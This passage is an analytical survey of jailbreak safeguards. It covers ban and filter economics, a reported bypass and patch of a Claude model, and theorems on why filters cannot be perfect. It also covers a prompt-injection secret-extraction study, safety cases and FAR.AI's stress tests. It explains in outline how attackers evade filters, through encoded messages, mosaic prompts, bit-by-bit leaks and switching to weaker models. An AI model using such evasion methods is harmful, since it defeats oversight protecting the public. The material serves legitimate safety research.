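Filters lower the chance that each try succeeds, while account bans reduce the number of tries. A toy model with invented numbers shows how much this can help. Each try has a chance *p* of 0.1% of succeeding, and each failed try has a chance *q* of 2% of leading to a ban. On every try, the attacker either succeeds, gets banned or carries on, so the chance of succeeding before a ban is:

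p / [p + (1 − p) × q] = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0477

An attacker with one account therefore succeeds about 5% of the time. With 20 accounts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.0477)²⁰ ≈ 0.62

An account lasts about 48 tries on average, so 20 accounts allow roughly 950 tries. An attacker who never faced a ban would have a similar chance of success, 63%, after 1,000 tries. The bans don't make each try less likely to succeed, but the attacker has to obtain 20 accounts.

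The provider could respond by banning more readily or by making accounts harder to get. Raising the ban probability from 2% to 20% cuts the attacker's chance of success with 20 accounts from 62% to about 10%. Limiting the attacker to two accounts instead cuts it to about 9%.

Stricter bans also remove more innocent users. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of legitimate messages and each block has a 20% chance of leading to a ban. A customer who sends 2,000 harmless messages would then have an 18% chance of losing the account, compared with 2% at the lower ban rate. The risk would be higher for a toxicologist, whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

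The model leaves out attackers' ability to learn from their failures and providers' ability to link accounts that belong to the same person. An attacker with a working jailbreak also stops making the failed attempts that lead to bans in this model, so the provider has to find the misuse by reviewing conversations later.

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts and receiving 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported 1.45 million bans and 52,000 appeals, 1,700 of which succeeded. The ban totals cover many kinds of violation, so they don't show how many tries a jailbreaker gets before a ban. Appeals are also a poor measure of wrongful bans, since some innocent users never appeal.

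Anthropic was introducing identity checks for a few uses of Claude in April 2026, according to a help page preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. If these checks work, they limit the number of accounts an attacker can open, because each account requires a new identity and not just a new email address.

### Fixing a jailbreak after someone reports it

The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Anthropic reports that the testers spent thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Within three days of the release, the US government had learned of a narrower bypass. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

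The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. The company restored access on 1 July with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic, judging its own product, considers the bypass minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also says US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

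The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. An Anthropic spokesperson had earlier told Fortune (2026), in a comment about another of the model's safeguards, that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

Developers also have to decide which jailbreak reports need the fastest response. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond their existing tools, works on more tasks, takes less effort to use and is easier to obtain. One that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the Amazon bypass would be near the bottom of the scale. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the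 severity.

The value of a patch depends on how many similar attacks it stops. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares patches that block only the attack someone found with patches that block a whole region of related attacks. If there are *N* equally likely attacks and testers find one at random each time, the average number of finds needed to patch them all one by one is:

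N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

If there are 1,000 equally likely attacks and each patch blocks only one, testers need about 7,500 searches on average to patch them all, because they keep finding attacks they have already patched. If the attacks fall into ten equally likely regions and each patch covers a whole region, the average is only 29. Patches that sometimes fail slow this process but don't stop it. If each search has a 5% chance of finding an attack in a given region, repairing that region takes an average of 20 searches when every patch works and 40 when only half do.

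However, a rarely found region can stay unpatched for a long time, and attackers may invent methods that nobody has listed. The figure of over 99% for Fable 5 covers the technique that Amazon reported, so it is weak evidence about related techniques. To measure a patch's wider value, testers would have to attack the system with new variants and check how it handles legitimate requests on the same subject.

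*PatchBench* (2026) collects prompts that drew usable harmful answers from particular models, leaving out vague or borderline cases. Researchers can use these prompts to test whether a patch that alters a model's internal values removes the harmful answer and whether it makes the model worse at handling similar prompts.

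## Why no absolute guarantee is available

A guarantee would have to cover attacks that nobody has found yet, as well as the known ones that patches stop. Several theorems suggest that some attacks will always remain, although they rest on assumptions that real systems may not meet. A proof of safety would also need an exact definition of "harmful", which nobody has. In practice, adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues re-examined.

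### A model as a mixture of two writers

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about models that usually behave well but still have some chance of behaving badly. A model learns from polite and abusive text alike, so its probabilities can be written as a weighted sum of two parts:

P = w × P₋ + (1 − w) × P₊

P₋ is the ill-behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and *w* is the weight of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes *w* very small, but the researchers assume it is not zero.

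A prompt changes the weights. If the ill-behaved part is much more likely than the well-behaved part to write a certain text, a prompt containing that text shifts the model towards the ill-behaved part. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the model continues as its ill-behaved part are:

w / (1 − w) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ill-behaved part's starting weight *w* is 1 in a million and that this part is 100 times as likely as the other part to write each sentence of the prompt. Three sentences multiply the odds of the ill-behaved part by a million, which makes the two parts about equally likely. After a fourth sentence, the ill-behaved part has about 99% of the weight.

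This works only if the two parts assign sufficiently different probabilities to prompts. The theorem therefore requires that, in text generated by the ill-behaved part, the logarithm of the ratio between the two parts' probabilities for the text grows by more than some fixed amount β per sentence on average, however long the text already is. After *n* sentences, the average log ratio is more than βn, so at least one text of that length must have a log ratio above βn. That text is the prompt in the theorem's conclusion.

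The theorem also assumes that every sentence has a true score for behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and that the ill-behaved part averages no better than some negative score γ after any prompt. It concludes that a prompt exists that brings the whole model's average to within ε of γ or lower. With natural logarithms, a sufficient length in sentences is:

[log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / β

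### What a thousandfold reduction achieves

The length depends on the logarithm of *w*, so making the ill-behaved part a thousand times smaller adds only log(1,000) / β, or about 6.9 / β, sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments with Meta's Llama models that log(1/w) could be between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. The table sets log(1/w) to 18, which makes *w* about 1 in 66 million, and ε to 0.1.

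| Weight of the ill-behaved part | Sentences needed if β = 5 | Sentences needed if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 66 million | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| A thousand times smaller | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| A million times smaller | 7.1 | 1.8 |

If training reduces the chance of harm a thousandfold, an attacker who repeats one prompt needs a thousand times as many tries, but an attacker who can write a better prompt needs to add only between a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences. Training that defeats simple repetition may therefore do little against the second attacker.

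The researchers extended the theorem to some common precautions. If the developer samples *n* answers and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs log(n) / β more sentences, so choosing from 1,000 answers adds the same length as making *w* a thousand times smaller would. If the developer puts safety instructions before the user's text, the length the attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for its well-behaved part, so the attacker has to write more text to outweigh them.

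To test the theory, the team trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to behave badly and used it to write prompts for the ordinary version. The ordinary model began to behave badly after a few sentences, consistent with the estimate of about three from the fitted values. The team also found that β was about five times larger after safety training than before it. They conjectured that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. If β rises fivefold, log(1/w) must also rise fivefold to keep the main term of the formula unchanged. A weight of 1 in 1,000 would therefore have to fall below 1 in 10¹⁵ for the training to make the required prompt longer.

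### Where the theorem may not apply

Anyone can split a model's probabilities into a better and a worse part, but the worse part may not stay bad after every prompt, and each new sentence may not keep separating the two. The researchers show that a prompt that elicits harmful text still exists if the separation fades slowly, although it has to be longer. The theorem does not apply if the separation fades quickly.

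The experiments tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which a model can display in any sentence. The theorem concerns the average score of the next sentence, but dangerous instructions have to be correct over several pages. If a model never learned a procedure, no part of it could write that procedure, even if the model behaves badly in other ways.

The theorem doesn't cover filters either. Choosing the best of *n* answers still returns an answer, but a filter can return nothing. An input filter may block the prompts that move the model towards its ill-behaved part, and the theorem doesn't show that some prompt can move the model that way and also get past the filters.

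A strict limit on prompt length could in principle stop users from eliciting harmful text, as Wolf and colleagues point out. Current models accept prompts as long as several books. But if a few sentences are enough to elicit harmful text, the limit would have to be so short that few people would find the model useful.

### Why no program can judge every text

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a separate program that checks everything the model writes can't be completely reliable either. Their first argument applies Rice's theorem to computer code, which language models often write. The theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

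The example of the office assistant's password gives an idea of why. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program would ever print the password. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then prints the password. The new program would print the password only if Q finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

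Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, so strictly it does not apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that checking what a program will do is still very hard in practice, and cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses. The theorem rules out a checker that sorts every program correctly, but it allows a cautious one that approves a program only if it can prove the program harmless. Such a checker would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject many harmless ones.

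The second argument holds even if memory is limited. A user and a model could use a code in which an innocent remark about the weather stands for the password. An output filter that receives only the remark cannot detect this. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some reversible code turns the first into the second, so any permitted text might be a forbidden one in disguise. A filter would have to block all text to be sure of blocking every disguised forbidden text.

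The proof requires a model that can follow any such code without mistakes and a filter that does not know the code. It therefore does not cover filters that receive the whole conversation, such as the exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Glukhov and colleagues accept that limit but argue that undecidability is still a problem for such filters.

### How harmless parts can add up

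Even a filter that classified every single text correctly could not guarantee safety, because a user can send prompts in separate conversations, get a permitted answer to each, and combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues call such prompts mosaic prompts. Many forbidden texts consist of parts that are harmless by themselves and have ordinary uses, so a filter can't block the parts without making the model much less useful.

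Even a filter that permits only the answers "yes" and "no" can let a password leak, because each answer can carry one bit of information. If the password has 12 characters of 8 bits each, 96 answers are enough to spell it out, though no single answer reveals it. The researchers conclude that an output filter can rule out this kind of leak only if it permits a single answer, because an answer that is always the same carries no information. The argument assumes that the model does as the user asks and that no input filter blocks the questions.

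Composition is less of a threat when the attacker doesn't know how the parts fit together. Someone who obtains the alphabet one letter at a time has, in a sense, all the parts of every dangerous text, but has learned nothing. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say that the practical risk has to be assessed case by case.

### An argument from counting possible answers

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) make a statistical argument in *Mission Impossible*. They divide a prompt into a concept (the information the user wants) and a query (how the user asks for it). An attacker keeps the concept and changes the query. Any harmful concept has many possible answers, some harmful and some safe, and the model gives each a probability. They assume that training lowers the probability of the harmful answers, but not to zero. They count the model as jailbroken if the harmful answers have a total probability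 of at least *p*, which means an attacker needs about 1/*p* tries or fewer to get one.

They also assume that an attacker can shift the model's probabilities by up to a distance ε by changing the query. The chance that the attacker finds a jailbreak is then at least:

1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(*a*) approaches 1 as *a* grows. The value of *a* rises with ε and with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The researchers expect *a* to be large because there are countless ways to write a harmful answer and people can supply only a limited number of safe ones. The factor γ (unrelated to the score in the previous theorem) measures how densely training concentrates models in the region where the attacker cannot reach a jailbreak, compared with an even spread of models over all possibilities.

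The result depends on γ being moderate, but safety training aims to make it enormous. If γ is large enough, the formula gives a negative number, which provides no information. The number of possible harmful answers also matters less if the model gives nearly all its probability to a few standard refusals. Since ε is an assumption, the theorem doesn't establish how far a real attacker can move a real model.

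The theory did suggest a useful change to training. Developers normally keep a model close to its earlier version while they train it to refuse, which also preserves some of the earlier version's harmful answers. For harmful requests, Su and colleagues kept the model close to a safer reference instead. Averaged over 11 kinds of test on HarmBench, the attack success rate fell from 42% to 37%, an improvement that still leaves the model far from safe.

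### Learning from the prompt

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, traces the weakness to the ability that makes language models useful, which is learning a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. Studies of small models suggest that this learning works like temporary training. If so, a prompt can temporarily undo the developer's safety training in the same way that it can teach the model a new table format.

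He supports this with a study in which real further training on as few as 100 harmful examples led a model to break its rules in over 99% of tests. A longer prompt leaves more room for temporary learning, so letting a model accept more text also helps attackers. He concludes that developers can't remove the weakness without making the model much less useful.

Millière's argument helps to explain why training alone has not solved the problem, but it is not a proof. As he acknowledges, most of the formal results on learning from prompts come from simplified models. The 99% figure comes from changing a model's weights, which a chat user can't do. His argument deals with safety training and developers' standing instructions, whereas separate filters don't have to learn from the user's prompt in this way.

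### An argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies a later version of this theorem to safeguards. He concludes that any set of safeguards will let some harmful prompts through.

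The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt *x* is longer than *n*". If a checker could prove such a statement for some harmful prompt when *n* is very large, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the prompt. This is a contradiction, because only programs longer than *n* can print that prompt. The checker therefore cannot prove any such statement for very large *n*, even though some are true.

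However, the unprovable statement concerns the length of programs, not harm. A filter could block every harmful prompt and still be unable to prove how long a program must be to print one. The proof therefore doesn't seem to support the conclusion about jailbreaks without a further step linking program length to harm. Vassilev also notes that the proof gives attackers no method, and recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules.

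### A failure that exists may be too costly to find

Even a proof that some prompt elicits harmful text would not show that anyone can find that prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. One successful prompt among them would make a guarantee false, but an attacker who tried prompts at random would have almost no chance of finding it.

Passwords have the same limitation. Some string of characters will open any given bank account, but this is not a concern because a good password takes too long to guess. Cryptographers accept that a key exists and estimate the work needed to find it. If a developer could show that finding any jailbreak would cost at least a billion dollars, that would be nearly as good as a guarantee.

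Wolf and colleagues come closer than the other theorists to addressing how much effort an attack takes, because they bound the length of the prompt. But a short prompt isn't necessarily easy to find. Their construction takes text from the ill-behaved part of the model, which an attacker can't access directly. In their experiments, they got around this by using a specially trained copy of a public model. Someone attacking a commercial service would need a good enough substitute.

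In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which an attacker can, with little computation, write harmful prompts that any filter much faster than the model will fail to distinguish from innocent ones. These prompts hide a request that the model has enough time to decode but the filter does not. They acknowledge that the models in their proof are contrived, so the result rules out a filter that works for every conceivable model, but not one that works for a particular model in use today.

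Experiments on real models show that finding a failure has often been practical. The evidence includes the adaptive attacks by Nasr's team, the jailbreaks that government testers found within hours, and the prices that FAR.AI measured. These results are a better reason to doubt a promise of perfect safety than any of the theorems. But they can't show that the next defence will fail too, and the effort needed to find a failure has risen sharply for some models and subjects.

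### The missing definition of harm

A proof needs an exact statement of what it proves, and the formal arguments about harm all assume one. Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a true score, and Su and colleagues label every answer as harmful or safe. In their work on output filters, Ball and colleagues imagine an oracle that measures harm, but neither the model nor the filter can consult it.

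No perfect harmfulness score exists for real text. Su and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, since culture, law and social norms all affect what people consider harmful. The same question may come from a nurse or a poisoner, so no rule based only on the text can always be right.

A developer could replace "harmful" with an exact criterion, such as "scores above 0.5 on this classifier". A program can then guarantee that no answer scoring above 0.5 reaches the user, but a harmful answer that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.1 will still get through.

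### Certificates against added text

Some defences come with a mathematical certificate for a narrower claim. Kumar and colleagues introduced erase-and-check in 2023 to counter attacks that add a string of meaningless characters to a harmful request. The simplest version covers attacks that add at most *d* tokens at the end. It deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to *d*, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system blocks the prompt.

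If the attacker added at most *d* tokens, one of the versions the filter checks is the original request. If the filter flags that request, the system blocks the altered prompt, whatever tokens were added. This proves that a filter catching 95% of a set of plain requests will catch at least 95% of them after any such addition, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

The certificate doesn't cover longer additions, requests that the attacker has reworded, or the 5% of plain requests that the filter missed. The guarantee is absolute within its limits, but most of the attacks that worry developers today fall outside them.

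The number of checks grows quickly as a certificate covers more kinds of attack. Covering additions of up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt requires 21 checks. If an attacker can instead insert up to three tokens anywhere, and the resulting prompt is 100 tokens long, the defence has to check about 167,000 versions. More checks also produce more false refusals. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks block about 2% of harmless prompts.

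### Approved answers and simple rules

A developer could guarantee safety by blocking everyone, or could accept only approved questions and return only approved answers that a person has read. Glukhov and colleagues describe the second system as a large lookup table. It can't produce an unexpected answer, but it also loses most of what people want from a language model.

Individually approved answers might still combine into something harmful. With 1,000 answers there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, more than any team could read. A bank whose assistant only gives opening hours and card fees can reasonably ignore this risk, because no combination of those answers is dangerous.

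A developer can guarantee properties that a simple program can check in every answer, such as having no more than 500 characters, containing only digits or not including a certain string. These checks don't depend on what the text means, and no prompt can create an exception to them. The guarantees hold as long as the program has no bugs and every answer passes through it.

### Protecting a secret string

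*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of check with defences that rely on a model's judgement. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, into the standing instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched off the model's built-in safety filters. A second copy of the model then tried to extract the secrets. It sent ten attacks per round, studied the replies and refined the most successful ones.

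A program scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for other parts of the instructions. The researchers counted a defence as broken when a reply reached 0.9, and stopped after 500 rounds if none did.

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
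| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Output filter | Not broken in 500 |
| All of these together | Not broken in 500 |

The last defence to break had looked strong in a first test of 25 rounds, with a worst score of 0.05. By round 277, after about 2,770 attacks, the worst score was 0.95. Scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so a short test gave almost no warning. The researchers seem to have run one long campaign against each of these defences, so the gap between 247 and 277 rounds may be due to chance.

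The output filter was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions. The team tested it three more times alone and three times combined with the other defences, for 500 rounds each, and recorded no leaks. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. When they removed the filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, with a worst score of 0.1, too low for even one complete secret. Several defences that had failed separately gave much better protection together, at least over 500 rounds.

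The perfect record is limited evidence because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact matches, so the filter blocked nearly everything that the scoring program could have counted as a leak. If the model had written a secret in code or described it in other words, neither program would have detected it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this, and also mention attackers who worked out information from changes in the model's refusals, without the model ever writing the secret. The test therefore shows that the filter stopped exact copies, as its design ensures, but the number of disguised leaks that got through is unknown.

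Even this limited guarantee is possible only because a secret string is easy to specify. The developer knows all three secrets in advance, and a program can compare them with a reply character by character. Everyone who runs the comparison gets the same result. The developer has no such list of harmful instructions, because the same instructions can be worded in too many ways. If a text has 20 sentences and each could be written in ten ways, there are 10²⁰ versions with the same meaning, not counting translations and summaries.

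Protecting the secret itself, rather than its exact spelling, again requires judging what replies mean. A rule against revealing anything about the password would have to cover codes, hints and answers spread over many conversations. Deep and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep secrets out of the model's instructions and let a separate program use them when needed. Developers can't keep chemistry knowledge out of the model in the same way, because legitimate answers need much of the same knowledge as dangerous ones.

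## Using a residual rate to decide on release

Developers can't promise that a model will never produce harmful text, so before each release they have to decide whether the residual rate is low enough. The residual rate is how often the model still produces harmful text with all safeguards on. The rate alone isn't enough to decide this, because 1% could mean that the model wrote a few insulting poems or that it gave a few people working instructions for a nerve agent.

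### From a failure rate to expected harm

To estimate the harm from misuse, a developer needs to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how much effort each will spend, how likely that effort is to succeed, how much the answers will help them, and how much damage they will do. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people a year seek a model's help with an attack that would kill about 100 people.

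| Effort | People a year | Chance of getting the answers | Expected number who get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evening | 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| One week | 90 | 5% | 4.5 |
| Three months | 10 | 60% | 6.0 |

On average, 11.4 people a year get the answers, and just over half of them are among the ten most persistent users. A developer who tested the model with only an evening's effort would have measured a rate of 0.1% and expected one success a year.

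Most people who get the answers will still fail to carry out the attack. If the answers raise each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 1.1%, the model adds an average of 0.114 attacks a year, or about one every nine years. Those attacks would cause an average of 11.4 deaths a year. A developer or regulator can compare that figure with a limit set in advance and with the model's benefits.

All of these inputs are uncertain. Suppose that the number of people could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the chance of success by a factor of 2, the help gained by a factor of 10 and the damage by a factor of 5. If the errors are independent, the combined factor *F* is roughly:

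log F = √[(log 3)² + (log 2)² + (log 10)² + (log 5)²], so F ≈ 22

The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 250 deaths a year. Knowing the chance of success exactly would reduce the uncertainty factor only from 22 to 20, while knowing exactly how much the answers help would reduce it to 8. In this example, more red teaming would hardly improve the estimate, and the developer would learn more by studying how much the answers help.

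The chance of success is still worth measuring because safeguards change it more directly than any other part of the chain. Halving it at every level of effort halves the expected deaths, whatever the true total. This holds only if the rest of the chain stays the same. If a new model's safeguards fail half as often but its harmful answers help three times as much, the expected harm rises by 50%.

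### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant. It argues that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a chosen amount of expected large-scale harm. The attackers it considers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and each spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

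Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a determined user would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red-teamer that relates hours of work to requests fulfilled. Banning red-teamers would interrupt the test, so when they would have lost their accounts, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty instead. Another team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

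The next step converts this effort into risk. If *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success after time *t*, then:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this risk for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the curve for the unprotected model, apparently a misprint.) Experts estimate *a*, *D*, f(t) and the chance of success without the assistant. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities inform the curve for the unprotected assistant, and the red-team results show how far safeguards shift it:

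p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number a novice makes per day with the unprotected assistant, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time it takes to get *r* answers past the safeguards. If a novice making 5 requests a day has a 10% chance of success after 500 requests, which take 100 days, and evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice reaches the same 10% chance after 160 days.

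The following table continues this invented example with 100 attempts a year. For simplicity, an attempt has a 10% chance of success if it lasts long enough and no chance otherwise.

| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 160 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 30 | 3.0 |

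The safeguarded assistant adds 0.8 successful attacks a year, compared with 2.8 for the unprotected one. The developer multiplies 0.8 by the damage per attack and releases the assistant only if the result is below the chosen limit. The safeguards can reduce the risk without stopping everyone, because most people give up before spending the extra 60 days.

Those 60 days could disappear suddenly if someone published a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, look for jailbreaks online and buy them on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices needed time to use the answers. The month is arbitrary, and would be too long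 for an attack that takes only a few days to prepare.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. The weakest assumption is probably that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes, and doesn't change the number of attempts. An assistant that makes an attack look feasible might encourage more people to try. If it doubled the attempts from 100 to 200 a year, the safeguarded assistant would lead to 2.0 successes instead of 1.0, and the uplift would rise from 0.8 to 1.8. Red teaming can't measure this effect, so the developer has to rely on expert judgement.

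### Who decides what is sufficient

The safety case follows a five-step process from the UK AI Security Institute, and several of the institute's staff helped write the case. Developers state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The list should cover measures that block harmful output, measures that keep attackers from getting access, and measures that keep the others effective over time. The institute also recommends letting outsiders review the final justification. The process sets no maximum failure rate, and the institute says in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, its summary of the safety case, that some developers may need stricter thresholds than others.

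Developers' own rules also leave room for some risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". Staff must report the residual risk, an internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and company leadership makes the final decision.

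The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The objection is fair, because two people could agree that a model's residual rate is 1% and still disagree about whether OpenAI has met its own standard. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work.

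OpenAI's 2025 framework had no safeguard standard for "Critical" capabilities, which could create entirely new routes to severe harm, and required the company to halt development until it had one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as GPT-6 Astra neared that level in cybersecurity. The 2025 wording may therefore no longer apply. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the company released Astra in September as its first model at the Critical level, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

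In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol". That comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether the total risk rose or fell, because Astra is also much better at hacking and each successful jailbreak could do more damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the broader question of whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". The company says it has introduced safety cases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

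Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) uses similarly flexible language. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". It does commit to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, a requirement that is easier to test.

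*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research paper separate from the company's release rules, also calls for safety cases to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low" rather than zero.

### A minimum that every model should meet

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, sets out what no developer has an excuse for failing to do, without addressing how much safety is enough. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the common jailbreaks it lists, alone or in combination, can reliably get operational help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, several leading models fall short.

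FAR.AI calls the standard a floor because passing it proves much less than failing it. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the list, including those that adapt to its responses, and may be unsafe on other subjects. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that other developers already block with publicly described methods, so its developer could have prevented the failure.

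The word "reliably" also allows a substantial residual rate. If the best attack on a model worked 70% of the time, it would fall below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, but few people would call the model safe.

The results for xAI's Grok show why the standard has to cover each domain separately. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the minimum standard when they buy AI systems and use it to decide which models need more testing.

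### When attackers can use another model

When one model refuses a request, the user can try another model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with public weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every direct harmful request, but three simple jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

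The most successful of the three jailbreaks worked every time and took about 15 minutes. Somebody had shared it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one without changes. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model remained nearly as capable as before in biology, chemistry and coding.

The researchers describe the attackers as low-skill because the methods are simple, but the researchers ran the attacks themselves instead of recruiting novices. Still, copying a published jailbreak takes little skill. The researchers tested the model through DeepSeek's own interface, where the company could still add filters, but Struppek and colleagues warn that a shared jailbreak could keep working indefinitely on downloaded copies.

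A weak model limits how much a strong model's safeguards can reduce the total risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that answers from a strong model raise an attacker's chance of causing harm by 10 percentage points and answers from a weaker model raise it by 4. The attacker has a 1% chance of jailbreaking the strong model and a 98% chance of jailbreaking the weak one. With only the weak model available, the attacker gains an average of:

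0.98 × 4 = 3.92 points

An attacker who tries the strong model first and then turns to the weak one gains:

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.98 × 4 ≈ 3.98 points

The strong model therefore adds about 0.06 points. Reducing its failure rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut that to 0.006 points, but the attacker would still get more than 3.9 points from the weak model. Better safeguards on the weak model would now benefit society far more. But if the strong model had no safeguards, the attacker would gain the full 10 points. Its safeguards still prevent about 6 points of additional risk, because the weak model can't provide all the same help.

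The calculation assumes that every attacker who is refused switches to another model. Some will give up, and others may attract attention while they try several models. The result also depends on the gap in capability between the strong model and the weaker one. If the weaker model's answers became as useful as the strong model's, the strong model's safeguards would prevent almost no harm.

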